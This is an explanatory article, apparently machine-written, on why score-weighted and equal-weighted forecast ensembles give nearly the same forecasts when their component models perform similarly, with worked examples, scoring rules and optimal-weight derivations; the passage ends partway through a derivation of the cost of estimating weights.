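# Why score-weighted and equal-weighted forecast ensembles converge when their models perform similarly

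## Ensembles, scores and three ways to set the weights

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one. Forecasters use ensembles for the weather, economic growth, electricity demand and epidemics. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to 1906, when Francis Galton noticed that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its actual weight. The modern literature starts with a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who worked out how to combine two forecasts so that the combined error varies as little as possible.

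The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish an ensemble forecast for influenza every week of the season. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) for early December used 53 forecasts from 43 modeling groups and predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 admissions nationally in the week ending December 19.

The models that go into an ensemble are its component models. With K of them, most ensembles take the form

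$$f = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_K f_K$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast of model i and $w_i$ its weight, and the weights usually sum to one. Someone has to choose those weights.

In a hypothetical example, models A, B and C forecast how many patients a city's hospitals will admit each day. Today's forecasts are 498, 501 and 507. If each model has a weight of one third, the ensemble forecast is 502.

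### Scoring a forecast

Each of these figures is a point forecast, meaning a single number. Point forecasts are usually scored by squared error. If the ensemble forecasts 502 patients and 510 arrive, the error is 8 and the squared error is 64. The average of the squared errors over many days is the mean squared error. The absolute error, 8 in this example, gives less weight to rare large misses. Lower is better for both scores.

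Epidemic forecasters mostly work with quantiles, because a point forecast doesn't show how far off it may be. The 0.9 quantile of a forecast is the value that the outcome should fall at or below with probability 0.9. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound a central 80% prediction interval, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, asked each team for 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99.

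Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score forecasts of this kind. For one central interval from l to u, with nominal coverage 1 − α, and an outcome y, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

The symbol **1**(·) equals one when the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. The first term is a charge for width. The other two are penalties for an outcome below or above the interval, and they grow with the distance of the miss. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines J such intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

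$$WIS = \frac{1}{J+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\alpha_j}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_j}\right)$$

Suppose model B forecasts a median of 501 patients, with a single 80% interval from 488 to 514. If 510 patients arrive, the interval score is the width, 26, and the WIS is (4.5 + 2.6)/1.5, about 4.7. If 520 arrive, the outcome is 6 above the interval, so the interval score is 26 + 10 × 6 = 86 and the WIS is 12.1. With an interval twice as wide, from 475 to 527, the WIS would be 6.5 and 9.8 respectively, so the extra width worsens the score on an ordinary day and improves it on a surprising one. The score is also proper, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting anything other than what they believe.

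The WIS is in the units of the data (here, patients), and with no intervals it equals the absolute error, |y − m|. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Many evaluations report it alongside the absolute error, including *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026), which covers the European forecasting hub for respiratory disease.

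The standard score for a probability forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A model that gives a 0.7 chance to "more than 500 admissions" scores 0.09 if 510 patients arrive and 0.49 if 490 do. Summing the Brier score for the event "at most $x$ admissions" over every possible $x$ gives the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates for forecasts given as quantiles.

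### Why averaging helps

In the example, each model's error has two parts. One, with variance 80, is a shock that all three models share, such as a sudden outbreak or a batch of late reports. The other is specific to each model and has variance 10 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. All the parts average zero over time and are independent. The models' mean squared errors are then 90, 100 and 110, so A is the most accurate.

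When the three forecasts go into a plain average, the shared shock passes through untouched, because it sits in full in each of them. The models' own errors partly cancel. Each enters with weight 1/3, so its variance enters with weight 1/9, and the expected squared error of the mean is

$$80 + \frac{10+20+30}{9} = 80 + \frac{60}{9} = 86.67$$

That is lower than A's 90, even though two thirds of the weight goes to models worse than A. If the three models had the same overall accuracy but shared no shock, the figure would be 300/9, or 33.3.

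*About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (Käso, 2020) gives the general rule for unbiased forecasts. With K models, the squared error of the plain average equals 1/K times the average variance of the models' errors plus (K − 1)/K times their average covariance. In the example that is 100/3 + 160/3, again 86.67. As K grows, the error approaches the average covariance, which is 80 here. A hundred models with the same average variance and covariance as A, B and C would reduce the error only to 80.2.

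Real models often make similar errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) calculated pairwise correlations between the errors of models that forecast COVID-19 cases for the US Hub. The average correlation was about 0.60, compared with about 0.8 in the invented example, and many pairs exceeded 0.95. They attribute this to the models using a narrow set of methods and the same surveillance data. They also cite results for the Hub's forecasts of deaths between April 2020 and November 2021, in which the ensemble's absolute error was 0.66 of a naive baseline's, against 0.87 for the median model and 0.67 for the best one. The ensemble barely beat the best model, but Dudley and Eisenberg point out that nobody can know in advance which model will be best.

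Averaging does not always beat the best model either. If the variance of C's own error rises from 30 to 100, the mean's expected squared error becomes 94.4, which is worse than A's alone. Käso's algebra does guarantee that the mean of unbiased forecasts has an expected squared error no larger than that of the worst forecast.

### Mean, score-based and regression-based weights

**Equal weights** give every model the same share, and the ensemble is the plain mean:

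$$w_i = \frac{1}{K}$$

**Score-based weights** come from a formula applied to each model's own past score $S_i$, most simply in inverse proportion to it:

$$w_i = \frac{1/S_i}{1/S_1 + \dots + 1/S_K}$$

**Regression-based weights** come from a joint fit. The forecaster looks for the combination of all the models that would have matched past outcomes best, usually with the condition that the weights sum to one:

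$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_K} \; \sum_t \left(y_t - \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i f_{i,t}\right)^2$$

where t runs over past days.

Score-based and regression weights both use the models' past errors. A score-based weight depends only on how large each model's errors were, while a regression weight also depends on how the models' errors moved together. In a regression, a mediocre model can therefore get a large weight if its errors tend to offset those of the others, and a good model that mostly duplicates a better one may get almost none. Regression needs much more information because it has to account for every pair of models. Three models form three pairs, but the 53 forecasts in CDC's December ensemble form 1,378. Wang and colleagues note that the sum-to-one regression yields exactly the weights that Bates and Granger called "optimal", a term still in use although in practice the weights are estimates.

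All of this also applies to quantile forecasts, one quantile level at a time. For instance, *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025) computes the ensemble's 0.9 quantile as a weighted average of the models' 0.9 quantiles, and does the same at the other six levels it uses. A quantile score then replaces the squared error in setting the weights.

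A single number helps to describe how concentrated a set of weights is. For non-negative weights that sum to one, the effective number of models is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_K^2}$$

The effective number of models equals the actual number, K, when the weights are equal, and 1 when one model has all the weight. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 2.6 effective models, and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.2. The measure depends only on the weights, so three near-copies of one model, each with a weight of one third, count as three even if their errors barely cancel.

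### The median

Several routinely used ensembles take the median of the component forecasts instead of the mean. In the example, the median is 501 and the mean is 502, a negligible difference. But if a typing error changed C's forecast from 507 to 807, the mean would rise to 602 while the median stayed at 501. With quantile forecasts, the forecaster again combines each level separately, for example by taking the median of all the 0.9 quantiles.

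This robustness makes the median attractive to public health agencies, which must publish on schedule with whatever forecasts the teams have submitted. Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, ran the experiments that informed the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's methods. They judged an equally weighted median of all the forecasts a good choice when component forecasts are sometimes out of line with the reported data and the models' relative performance shifts over time. The national flu ensemble in CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* is also a median.

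Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Of the older studies that Wang and colleagues review, one found no significant difference between the mean and the median, one favored the mean, and others recommended the median. The median has no fixed weights. Each day it gives full weight to the middle forecast, and the others only determine which forecast that is, so the effective number of models does not directly apply to it. It still belongs with the mean because both treat every model alike and need no past data.

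### Training data and test data

Score-based and regression-based weights are estimated from a past period called the training window. They should be tested on data from a later period that was not used to set them. This matters most for regression. Equal weights are one of the combinations a regression can produce, so its squared error on the training window can never be larger than that of the equal-weighted mean. A smaller error there therefore doesn't show that the regression will forecast better in the future.

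The past errors must come from real forecasts, issued before the outcome was known. The forecaster also has to decide how far back to look. An expanding window keeps the whole record, while a rolling window drops old days as new ones arrive. The rolling window therefore follows changes in the models faster, but its weights are noisier when the window is short.

Late data also make recent forecasts harder to score. Amaral and colleagues worked with German COVID-19 hospitalization counts that the authorities kept revising for weeks. They treated a count as final after 40 days and trained on the previous 90 days where they could. The most recent part of that window was the most relevant to current performance, but it had no final counts to score against, so they had to leave it out or fill it in with estimates.

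### The forecast combination puzzle

By the late 1980s there was a large literature on choosing better weights, but little sign that they helped. In *Combining forecasts*, a review with an annotated bibliography of more than 200 items, Clemen (1989) observed that the simple average had been best or almost best in many studies. Clemen asked why it works so well and under what conditions other methods work better.

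Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, found the same result in macroeconomics. They forecast economic growth using data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were those whose weights responded least to recent results. This was so even though forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and from country to country, which might seem to favor weights that adapt quickly. Stock and Watson found this hard to reconcile with the standard theory, which assumes a stable environment.

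According to Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) describes the puzzle more mildly, as the finding that optimized combinations do not generally outperform simple ones, which allows for the two performing equally well.

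With an unlimited record and an unchanging world, a regression would do no worse than the mean, because it could settle on equal weights if nothing better existed. On the records forecasters actually have, it often does worse, so even equal performance needs an explanation.

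## Computing weights from scores, and when they come out equal

Score-weighted and equal-weighted ensembles converge largely because similar scores give similar weights, which produce almost the same forecast as the mean. In the invented example, the mean squared errors of models A, B and C are 90, 100 and 110. Their reciprocals are 0.0111, 0.0100 and 0.0091, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.368 for A, 0.331 for B and 0.301 for C. With these weights, today's ensemble forecast is 501.7 patients, compared with 502.0 with equal weights.

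The expected squared error barely moves either. With these weights it is

$$80 + 0.368^2 \times 10 + 0.331^2 \times 20 + 0.301^2 \times 30 = 86.26$$

The figure for the equal-weighted mean is 86.67, so weighting by score improves on it by half a percent. The effective number of models is 2.98 out of a possible 3.

### Formulas that turn scores into weights

Bates and Granger suggested inverse-score weights because the correlations that "optimal" weights depend on are hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues set out several versions, which differ in how they treat old errors. One counts only a fixed number of the most recent errors. Another counts every error but divides its importance by a factor γ ≥ 1 for each period that passes. With γ = 1.05 and daily data, today's error counts about twice as much as one from two weeks ago. A third mixes the previous period's weights with newly computed ones,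 so the weights change gradually.

The forecaster also has to choose the score, which affects how equal the weights are. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* gives the inverse formula for any loss function, and the 2025 paper cites earlier work that used the mean squared error or its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE). Taking the square root roughly halves the percentage differences between the scores, so the inverse-RMSE weights in the example are flatter, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The WIS and the absolute error do not square the misses, so they also tend to give flatter weights.

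Raising the inverse score to a power θ makes the strength of the weighting adjustable:

$$w_i = \frac{(1/S_i)^\theta}{(1/S_1)^\theta + \dots + (1/S_K)^\theta}$$

Amaral and colleagues use this form for their COVID-19 hospitalization data. At θ = 0 every term equals one and the weights are equal. At θ = 1 the formula is the ordinary inverse score, and as θ grows the best model takes over. Economists had covered the same range earlier. Stock and Watson, in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, compared equal weights, weights in inverse proportion to the mean squared error, and a rule that puts all the weight on whichever method currently has the lowest error. For the invented example, the range looks like this:

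| θ | Weights of A, B and C | Effective number of models | Today's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.00 | 502.0 |
| 1 | 0.368, 0.331, 0.301 | 2.98 | 501.7 |
| 2 | 0.403, 0.327, 0.270 | 2.92 | 501.4 |
| 5 | 0.511, 0.302, 0.187 | 2.58 | 500.6 |
| 10 | 0.674, 0.235, 0.091 | 1.93 | 499.5 |
| 50 | 0.995, 0.005, 0.000 | 1.01 | 498.0 |

The US forecasting hubs have tested an exponential form instead. Ray and colleagues used it for COVID-19 cases and deaths, and Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, used it for influenza admissions:

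$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\theta r_i}}{e^{-\theta r_1} + \dots + e^{-\theta r_K}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the model's relative WIS over the training window. Teams sometimes skip weeks, and a team that skipped the hard ones would have a misleadingly good average. Ray and colleagues therefore compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both models made. They compute the ratio of the two mean scores in each pair, take the geometric mean of each model's ratios, and rescale the result so that a naive baseline has a relative WIS of 1. Each week they also choose θ by trying a grid of values and keeping the one whose ensemble would have scored best over the window. This adds one fitted parameter to the formula, regardless of the number of models.

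An exponential formula needs a score without units. With raw mean squared errors of 90, 100 and 110 and θ = 1, model A would get about 22,000 times the weight of model B. If the hospitals counted patients in thousands, the same errors would give weights equal to five decimal places.

The exponential and power forms give nearly the same weights when applied to relative scores (each score divided by the average) that are close together. This is because the power form is the exponential form applied to the logarithm of the score, and the logarithm of a number near 1 is almost the number minus 1. The relative scores in the example are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and with θ = 10 both forms give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to two decimals. Amaral and colleagues also found that the two forms behaved similarly on their data.

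A badly scaled exponential formula can make the weights nearly equal even when the models' errors differ substantially. *Specialist hybrid models with asymmetric training for malaria prevalence prediction* describes an ensemble of 20 neural networks that differ in their random starting values. Its weights are proportional to $e^{-s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the network's share of the total squared error of all 20. The shares average 0.05, so a network with twice the average squared error has a share of 0.10 and a weight only 5% below that of an average network. Even if one network made all the errors, the others' weights would be only 2.7 times its own, so near-equal weights from this formula are not evidence that the networks are equally good.

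### Weights from ranks

Other formulas use only the order of the scores, not their size. The simplest gives the model in rank i a weight proportional to 1/i. For three models, the weights are about 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. According to Wang and colleagues, rank-based weights are less sensitive to outliers. If one bad day multiplied model B's mean squared error by ten, the inverse-score formula would cut its weight from 0.33 to about 0.05, but its rank would only fall from second to third.

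Rank weights, however, do not become equal as the scores converge. Scores of 99.9, 100.0 and 100.1 give the same weights (0.545, 0.273 and 0.182) as scores of 90, 100 and 110. If chance reverses the order in the next training window, the first and third models swap weights. With ten models, the best gets 0.34 and the worst 0.03, however small the difference in their scores. Exponential rank weights have the same property, since each rank's weight is a fixed multiple of the weight below it.

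### Why the combined forecasts agree

The effect of near-equal scores on the forecast follows from a short derivation. Let $\bar S$ be the average score and write each model's score as

$$S_i = \bar S\,(1 + e_i)$$

so that $e_i$ is the model's relative distance from the average: −0.1 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C. These distances sum to zero. When they are small, $1/(1+e_i)$ is approximately $1 - e_i$, and the sum of these terms over all K models is approximately K. The inverse-score weights are therefore

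$$w_i \approx \frac{1 - e_i}{K}$$

A model whose score is 10% worse than average gets about 10% less than an equal share. For the example, the approximation gives 0.367, 0.333 and 0.300, close to the exact weights. Putting it into the combined forecast gives

$$\sum_i w_i f_i \;\approx\; \bar f - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i e_i f_i \;=\; \bar f - \operatorname{cov}(e, f)$$

where $\bar f$ is the plain mean. The last step holds because the $e_i$ average zero, which makes the sum a covariance, taken across the models, between their relative scores and today's forecasts. In the example it is

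$$\frac{(-0.1)(498) + (0)(501) + (0.1)(507)}{3} = 0.3$$

so the score-weighted forecast should be 0.3 below the mean. The exact difference is 0.298.

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so the two ensembles agree if any one of the three is small. The scores may be close together. Today's forecasts may be close together, in which case even very unequal weights make little difference. Or the scores may be nearly uncorrelated with the forecasts, for instance when some of the weaker models are above the mean and others are below it. If A and C both forecast 500.5 patients and B forecast 505, the mean would again be 502 and the weighted forecast would be within 0.01 of it.

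Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the difference cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.082 for the relative scores and 3.74 patients for the forecasts, so the limit is 0.31 patients. Today's difference of 0.30 patients is close to this limit because the forecasts happen to rise in the same order as the models' errors. Over many days, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.2 patients, while both ensembles typically miss the outcome by about 9 patients. A forecaster can calculate the limit before building an ensemble. If the relative scores have a standard deviation of 10% and the forecasts have one of 20 patients, inverse-score weights will move the forecast by at most 2 patients, or slightly more because the formula is approximate.

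A power θ multiplies the difference by θ, as long as each $θe_i$ is still small. In the example, doubling θ from 1 to 2 moves the forecast from 501.7 to 501.4, as expected. At θ = 10, the approximation gives 499.0, and the exact forecast is 499.5.

Ray and colleagues define the weighted median as the lowest forecast at which the accumulated weight reaches one half. With weights of 0.368, 0.331 and 0.301, the weighted median is B's forecast of 501, the same as the unweighted median. It stays at 501 until A's weight reaches 0.5, a little before θ = 5, and then drops to 498 in one step. Their software smooths this jump by interpolating between neighboring forecasts. A small change in the weights can therefore leave a median ensemble unchanged or, less often, move it further than it would move a mean.

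### Two published sets of weights

*Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026) forecasts disturbances such as flicker and voltage unbalance in the German and Estonian transmission grids. Domagk, Feistel and colleagues ran eight models on 716 weekly series and scored the models by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. The best model scored 18.2% and the worst 25.0%, but the inverse formula gives them weights of 0.144 and 0.104, compared with 0.125 under equal weighting. The effective number of models is 7.9 out of 8.

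They also tried rank weights, based on each model's average rank over the 716 series. No model was always first or always last, so the average ranks ranged only from 3.3 to 5.9. The resulting weights ranged from 0.09 to 0.16, whereas plain ranks of 1 to 8 would have given weights from 0.05 to 0.37.

For the best group of four models, the median had an error of 17.68%, compared with 17.74% for rank weights and 17.77% for inverse-score weights. The two weighted ensembles had an unfair advantage, because Domagk and colleagues computed the weights from the same 52 test weeks on which they compared the ensembles. They conclude that the combination method matters less than which and how many models are in the ensemble.

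In the second case, *Epidemiological patterns and surveillance-based forecasting of severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts monthly cases of this tick-borne disease in Jiangsu Province, China. It combines a seasonal time-series model (ARIMA), a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network (LSTM). Weighting by inverse RMSE gave these models weights of 0.373, 0.384 and 0.243. The network's RMSE was 58% larger than the random forest's, but the effective number of models was still 2.9. Weighting by inverse squared RMSE would have separated the models more, with weights of about 0.40, 0.43 and 0.17.

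Those weights came from how well the models fitted their own training data, and a flexible model can fit past data closely by fitting its noise. On the 108 training months, the random forest had the lowest RMSE of the three models, 4.85 against 4.98 for ARIMA, and it received the largest weight. On the next 24 months, its RMSE was 27.68, 81% higher than the 15.31 of ARIMA, the best model. The ensemble scored 16.25, better than two of its three components. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that in-sample weights may not reflect performance on new data. They did not test a plain average, so the study cannot show whether the weights helped. It does show that near-equal weights can come from scores that are a poor guide to how well the models will forecast.

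### Why different models get similar scores

Even genuine forecast scores can make models look more alike than they are, because every score contains the same unpredictable part of the outcome. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, describes each outcome in seasonal weather forecasting as a predictable signal plus noise that no model can predict:

$$y = \mu + \varepsilon$$

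If model i forecasts the signal with an error of its own, $f_i = \mu + u_i$, then its forecast error is $f_i - y = u_i - \varepsilon$. The noise ε is the same for every model. When it is independent of the models' own errors, the mean squared error of model i is

$$S_i = N + v_i$$

where N is the variance of the noise and $v_i$ the variance of the model's own error.

The example has N = 80 and own variances of 10, 20 and 30. Model C's own error variance is three times A's, but C's score is only 22% higher than A's (110 against 90). In general, with $\bar v$ the average own variance, a model's relative distance from the average score is

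$$e_i = \frac{v_i - \bar v}{N + \bar v}$$

C's own variance is 50% above average, but noise makes up four fifths of the average score, so C's score is only a fifth as far above average, at 10%. Without noise, the scores would be 10, 20 and 30, and the inverse-score weights would be 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. With a noise variance of 380, the weights would be 0.342, 0.333 and 0.325. The differences between the models are the same in all three cases.

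The shared part can include model error as well as noise in this strict sense. An error that all the models make raises all their scores just as noise does, and Weigel notes that the errors of real climate models are often highly correlated.

The shared part need not dominate every kind of score, though. Amaral and colleagues' inverse-score weights were close to equal for the median, but for the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles they were less equal and varied over time. The quantile score at the 0.025 level penalizes each patient of error 39 times as heavily when the outcome falls below the forecast quantile as when it falls above, so a model that tends to forecast too high gets large penalties there. One such model got little weight for the 0.025 quantile, and another that tended to forecast too low got little weight for the 0.975 quantile. So models that are almost interchangeable in the middle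 of the distribution can still differ clearly in the tails. The unequal tail weights widened the ensemble's intervals, although its overall score stayed close to that of the plain mean.

### When similar scores give unequal weights

A large θ gives models very different weights even when their scores are similar. With scores of 90, 100 and 110, θ = 10 gives model A two thirds of the weight and C only 0.09. In the example, the expected squared error is 85.9, lower than with equal weights, because the scores are known exactly and A really is the best model. With scores from a short training window, the same θ would amplify chance differences as much as real ones.

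Fitting θ to data can still produce a large value. In Amaral and colleagues' study, the fitted powers exceeded 1, which made the weights differ more between models than plain inverse scores would and change less smoothly over time. In Ray and colleagues' ensembles for COVID-19 cases, some models received so much weight that the team later tested upper limits on any one model's weight, discarding every θ that would break the limit. Frutos and colleagues adopted a limit of 0.3 for influenza, which keeps the effective number of models above about 3.5.

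Weights also become unequal when they depend on the total score over the record instead of the average. The best-known method of this kind is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the one that generated the data. It uses the log score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to what happened. If all the models start out equally probable, the weights are

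$$w_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{e^{-L_1} + \dots + e^{-L_K}}$$

where $L_i$ is the sum of model i's log scores over all past observations. This is the exponential formula again, except that the score keeps growing with the record. In terms of the average log score, θ equals the number of observations.

Suppose that two models' log scores differ by 0.02 per observation, which means that the better one typically gives the outcome about 2% more probability. With θ = 1, the average log scores would produce weights of 0.505 and 0.495. But the total log scores differ by 4 after 200 observations, so the odds in favor of the better model are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, and its weight is 0.98. Although the models remain just as similar, the odds grow from 2.7 to 1 after 50 observations to about 22,000 to 1 after 500.

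Akaike weights behave in the same way. A model's weight is proportional to e raised to minus half its Akaike information criterion, which is twice the total log score on the data used to fit the model, plus two for each fitted parameter. Two models with the same number of parameters and total log scores that differ by 4 would again get weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

The same thing happens with A, B and C. If each model issues a normal distribution with the correct variance for its errors, its weight after n independent days is roughly proportional to $S_i^{-n/2}$, which is the power formula with θ = n/2. Twenty days correspond to the θ = 10 row in the table above, and a hundred days to the θ = 50 row, where A has 99.5% of the weight. By then the method has correctly identified the best model, but the ensemble's expected squared error is 89.9, worse than the plain mean's 86.67.

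Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, points out that all exponential weights based on total scores tend to concentrate on the single best model as the sample grows, even when a combination would predict better. That is the right outcome if one of the models generated the data, but in forecasting usually none of them did. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Bayesian model averaging selects the model whose distribution is closest to the true one in the large-sample limit, whereas weights fitted to optimize the combination's score need not settle on one model. Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, regard this concentration on a single model as a form of overfitting when the true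 model is not in the set.

The method can also give nearly all the weight to a model that is no better than the others. Suppose that two models are equally good on average, but the difference between their log scores varies from one observation to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 200 independent observations, the total difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √200, or about 4.2. Chance alone will then produce odds of at least 70 to 1 for one model or the other about one time in three. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) shows that, in practice, nearly all the probability can go to one model on one dataset and to a different model on a slightly different dataset. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) likewise reports that the weights concentrate too readily on one model even when several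 predict about equally well.

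## How much better weights could gain, and what estimating them costs

Score-based weights don't account for correlations between the models' errors, so they are seldom the best weights. But in the invented example with models A, B and C, even the best weights would give an expected squared error only 1.4% lower than that of the plain mean. A forecaster estimating those weights needs about 140 days of past data just to match the mean.

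### The optimal weights

Bates and Granger derived optimal weights for two unbiased forecasts, and the argument extends to any number. It uses the error covariance matrix Σ, which has the variances of the models' errors on its diagonal and the covariances between them everywhere else. In the example, the shock that all three models share gives every pair a covariance of 80:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 90 & 80 & 80 \\ 80 & 100 & 80 \\ 80 & 80 & 110 \end{pmatrix}$$

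With weights that sum to one, the ensemble's expected squared error is $w^\top \Sigma w$, the sum of $w_i w_j \Sigma_{ij}$ over all pairs of models, including each model paired with itself. Suppose that a forecaster moves a little weight from C to A. The ensemble improves if A's error has a lower covariance with the ensemble's error than C's does. At the optimum no such move can help, so every model's error must have the same covariance with the error of the ensemble. Only one set of weights meets this condition and sums to one:

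$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\iota}{\iota^\top \Sigma^{-1}\iota}$$

where ι is a column of K ones. For two models with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, the first model's weight is

$$w_1^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}$$

With A and B alone, A's optimal weight is (100 − 80)/(90 + 100 − 160), or two thirds. With all three models, the optimal weights are 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182, in inverse proportion to the models' own variances of 10, 20 and 30. These weights give an expected squared error of 85.45, compared with 86.26 for inverse-score weights and 86.67 for the mean. Inverse-score weights achieve a third of the possible gain over the mean.

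### When equal weights are optimal

Under equal weights, the covariance of a model's error with the ensemble's error is the sum of that model's row in Σ, divided by K. Equal weights are therefore optimal exactly when every row has the same sum. In the example, the rows sum to 250, 260 and 270, so A should get more than a third of the weight and C less.

The best-known case in which the mean is optimal has equal variances and equal correlations, but the condition is much broader. *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives an example with four models of equal variance. Each model has one correlation with two of the others and a different correlation with the third. Every row of the covariance matrix contains the same four numbers in a different order, so the mean is optimal.

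Equal weights can be optimal even when the models' scores differ. Suppose A, B and C keep their mean squared errors of 90, 100 and 110, but the covariance is 80 between A and B, 70 between A and C, and 60 between B and C. Every row of the error covariance matrix now sums to 240, so equal weights are optimal. C's mean squared error is 22% higher than A's, but its errors covary less with those of the other two models. Inverse-score weights would shift weight from C to A and raise the expected squared error slightly, from 80 to 80.06.

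In *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, Chan and Pauwels (2015) proved a version of the condition. It requires the column of ones to be an eigenvector of the error covariance matrix, meaning that multiplying the matrix by that column gives a multiple of the column. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "Golden Criterion" in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*. They write that the literature had missed it, but Chan and Pauwels's result is equivalent.

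Equal scores do not make equal weights optimal. Three other invented models, D, E and F, each have an error variance of 100. D and E are near-duplicates whose errors have a correlation of 0.95, while the correlation of F with each of them is 0.6. Because the scores are identical, any score-based formula gives each model exactly one third, the same as equal weighting. But the rows of the covariance matrix have unequal sums (255, 255 and 220), so equal weights are not optimal. The optimal weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, which give D and E together only slightly more weight than F. Using them reduces the expected squared error from 81.1 to 79.4, or by 2.2%.

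The shortfall grows with the number of duplicates. In one of Elliott and Liao's simulations, eight models have equal error variances. Apart from a shock common to all eight, two models make unrelated errors and the other six make very similar ones. The optimal weights are one half for each of the first two and zero for the rest, which gives an average squared error of 1.500. With 100 observations to estimate the weights, inverse-score weights had an error of 1.735, the same as the plain mean. Regression-based weights had an error of 1.614, and a method that searched for the best group of models and took their plain average had an error of 1.530.

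### Why the loss is flat near the optimum

For weights that sum to one, the expected squared error above the minimum is

$$(w - w^*)^\top\, \Sigma\, (w - w^*)$$

The penalty depends on the square of the distance from the optimal weights, so small departures cost very little. In the example, the shared shock also drops out of the penalty, because every ensemble passes it on in full whatever the weights. Only the models' own variances remain:

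$$10\,(w_A - 0.545)^2 + 20\,(w_B - 0.273)^2 + 30\,(w_C - 0.182)^2$$

Equal weights give A 0.21 too little, B 0.06 too much and C 0.15 too much. These are large differences for weights, but the penalty is only 0.45 + 0.07 + 0.69 = 1.21, on an error of about 85. The penalty is proportional to the squared distance from the optimal weights, so a cautious adjustment can remove most of it. Moving halfway from equal to optimal weights, for example, removes three quarters.

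Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, proves that the variance of the shared shock, the unpredictable part common to all models, does not affect the optimal weights. But it adds equally to the errors of the optimal ensemble and the mean, so the relative difference between them shrinks as outcomes become harder to predict.

The example shows how strong the effect is. The optimal weights are 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182 in every row:

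| Variance of the shared shock | Error with optimal weights | Error of the mean | Excess error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.45 | 6.67 | 22% |
| 80 | 85.45 | 86.67 | 1.4% |
| 380 | 385.45 | 386.67 | 0.3% |

Inverse-score weights move toward equality when models perform similarly, but this doesn't mean that the optimal weights are nearly equal too. If the mean is hard to beat in such a case, it is usually because the possible gain is small.

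Elliott adds that shared shocks can make forecasters seem to copy each other. If the outcome jumps for reasons nobody could foresee, all the forecasts fall on the same side of it, even if they were evenly spread around the best possible forecast.

### What estimating the weights costs

Nobody knows the covariance matrix in practice, so forecasters have to estimate the weights by regression on past data. The error this adds is easiest to derive for two models. Let d be the difference between their forecasts and $V^*$ the expected squared error with optimal weights. If the estimated weight is off by δ, the ensemble forecast shifts by δd. At the optimum, the ensemble's error is uncorrelated with d, because otherwise changing the weights would reduce the expected squared error. The shift therefore raises the expected squared error from $V^*$ to $V^* + \delta^2 \operatorname{var}(d)$.

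The standard regression formula gives the variance of δ after n independent training days as approximately

$$\operatorname{var}(\delta) \approx \frac{V^*}{n \operatorname{var}(d)}$$

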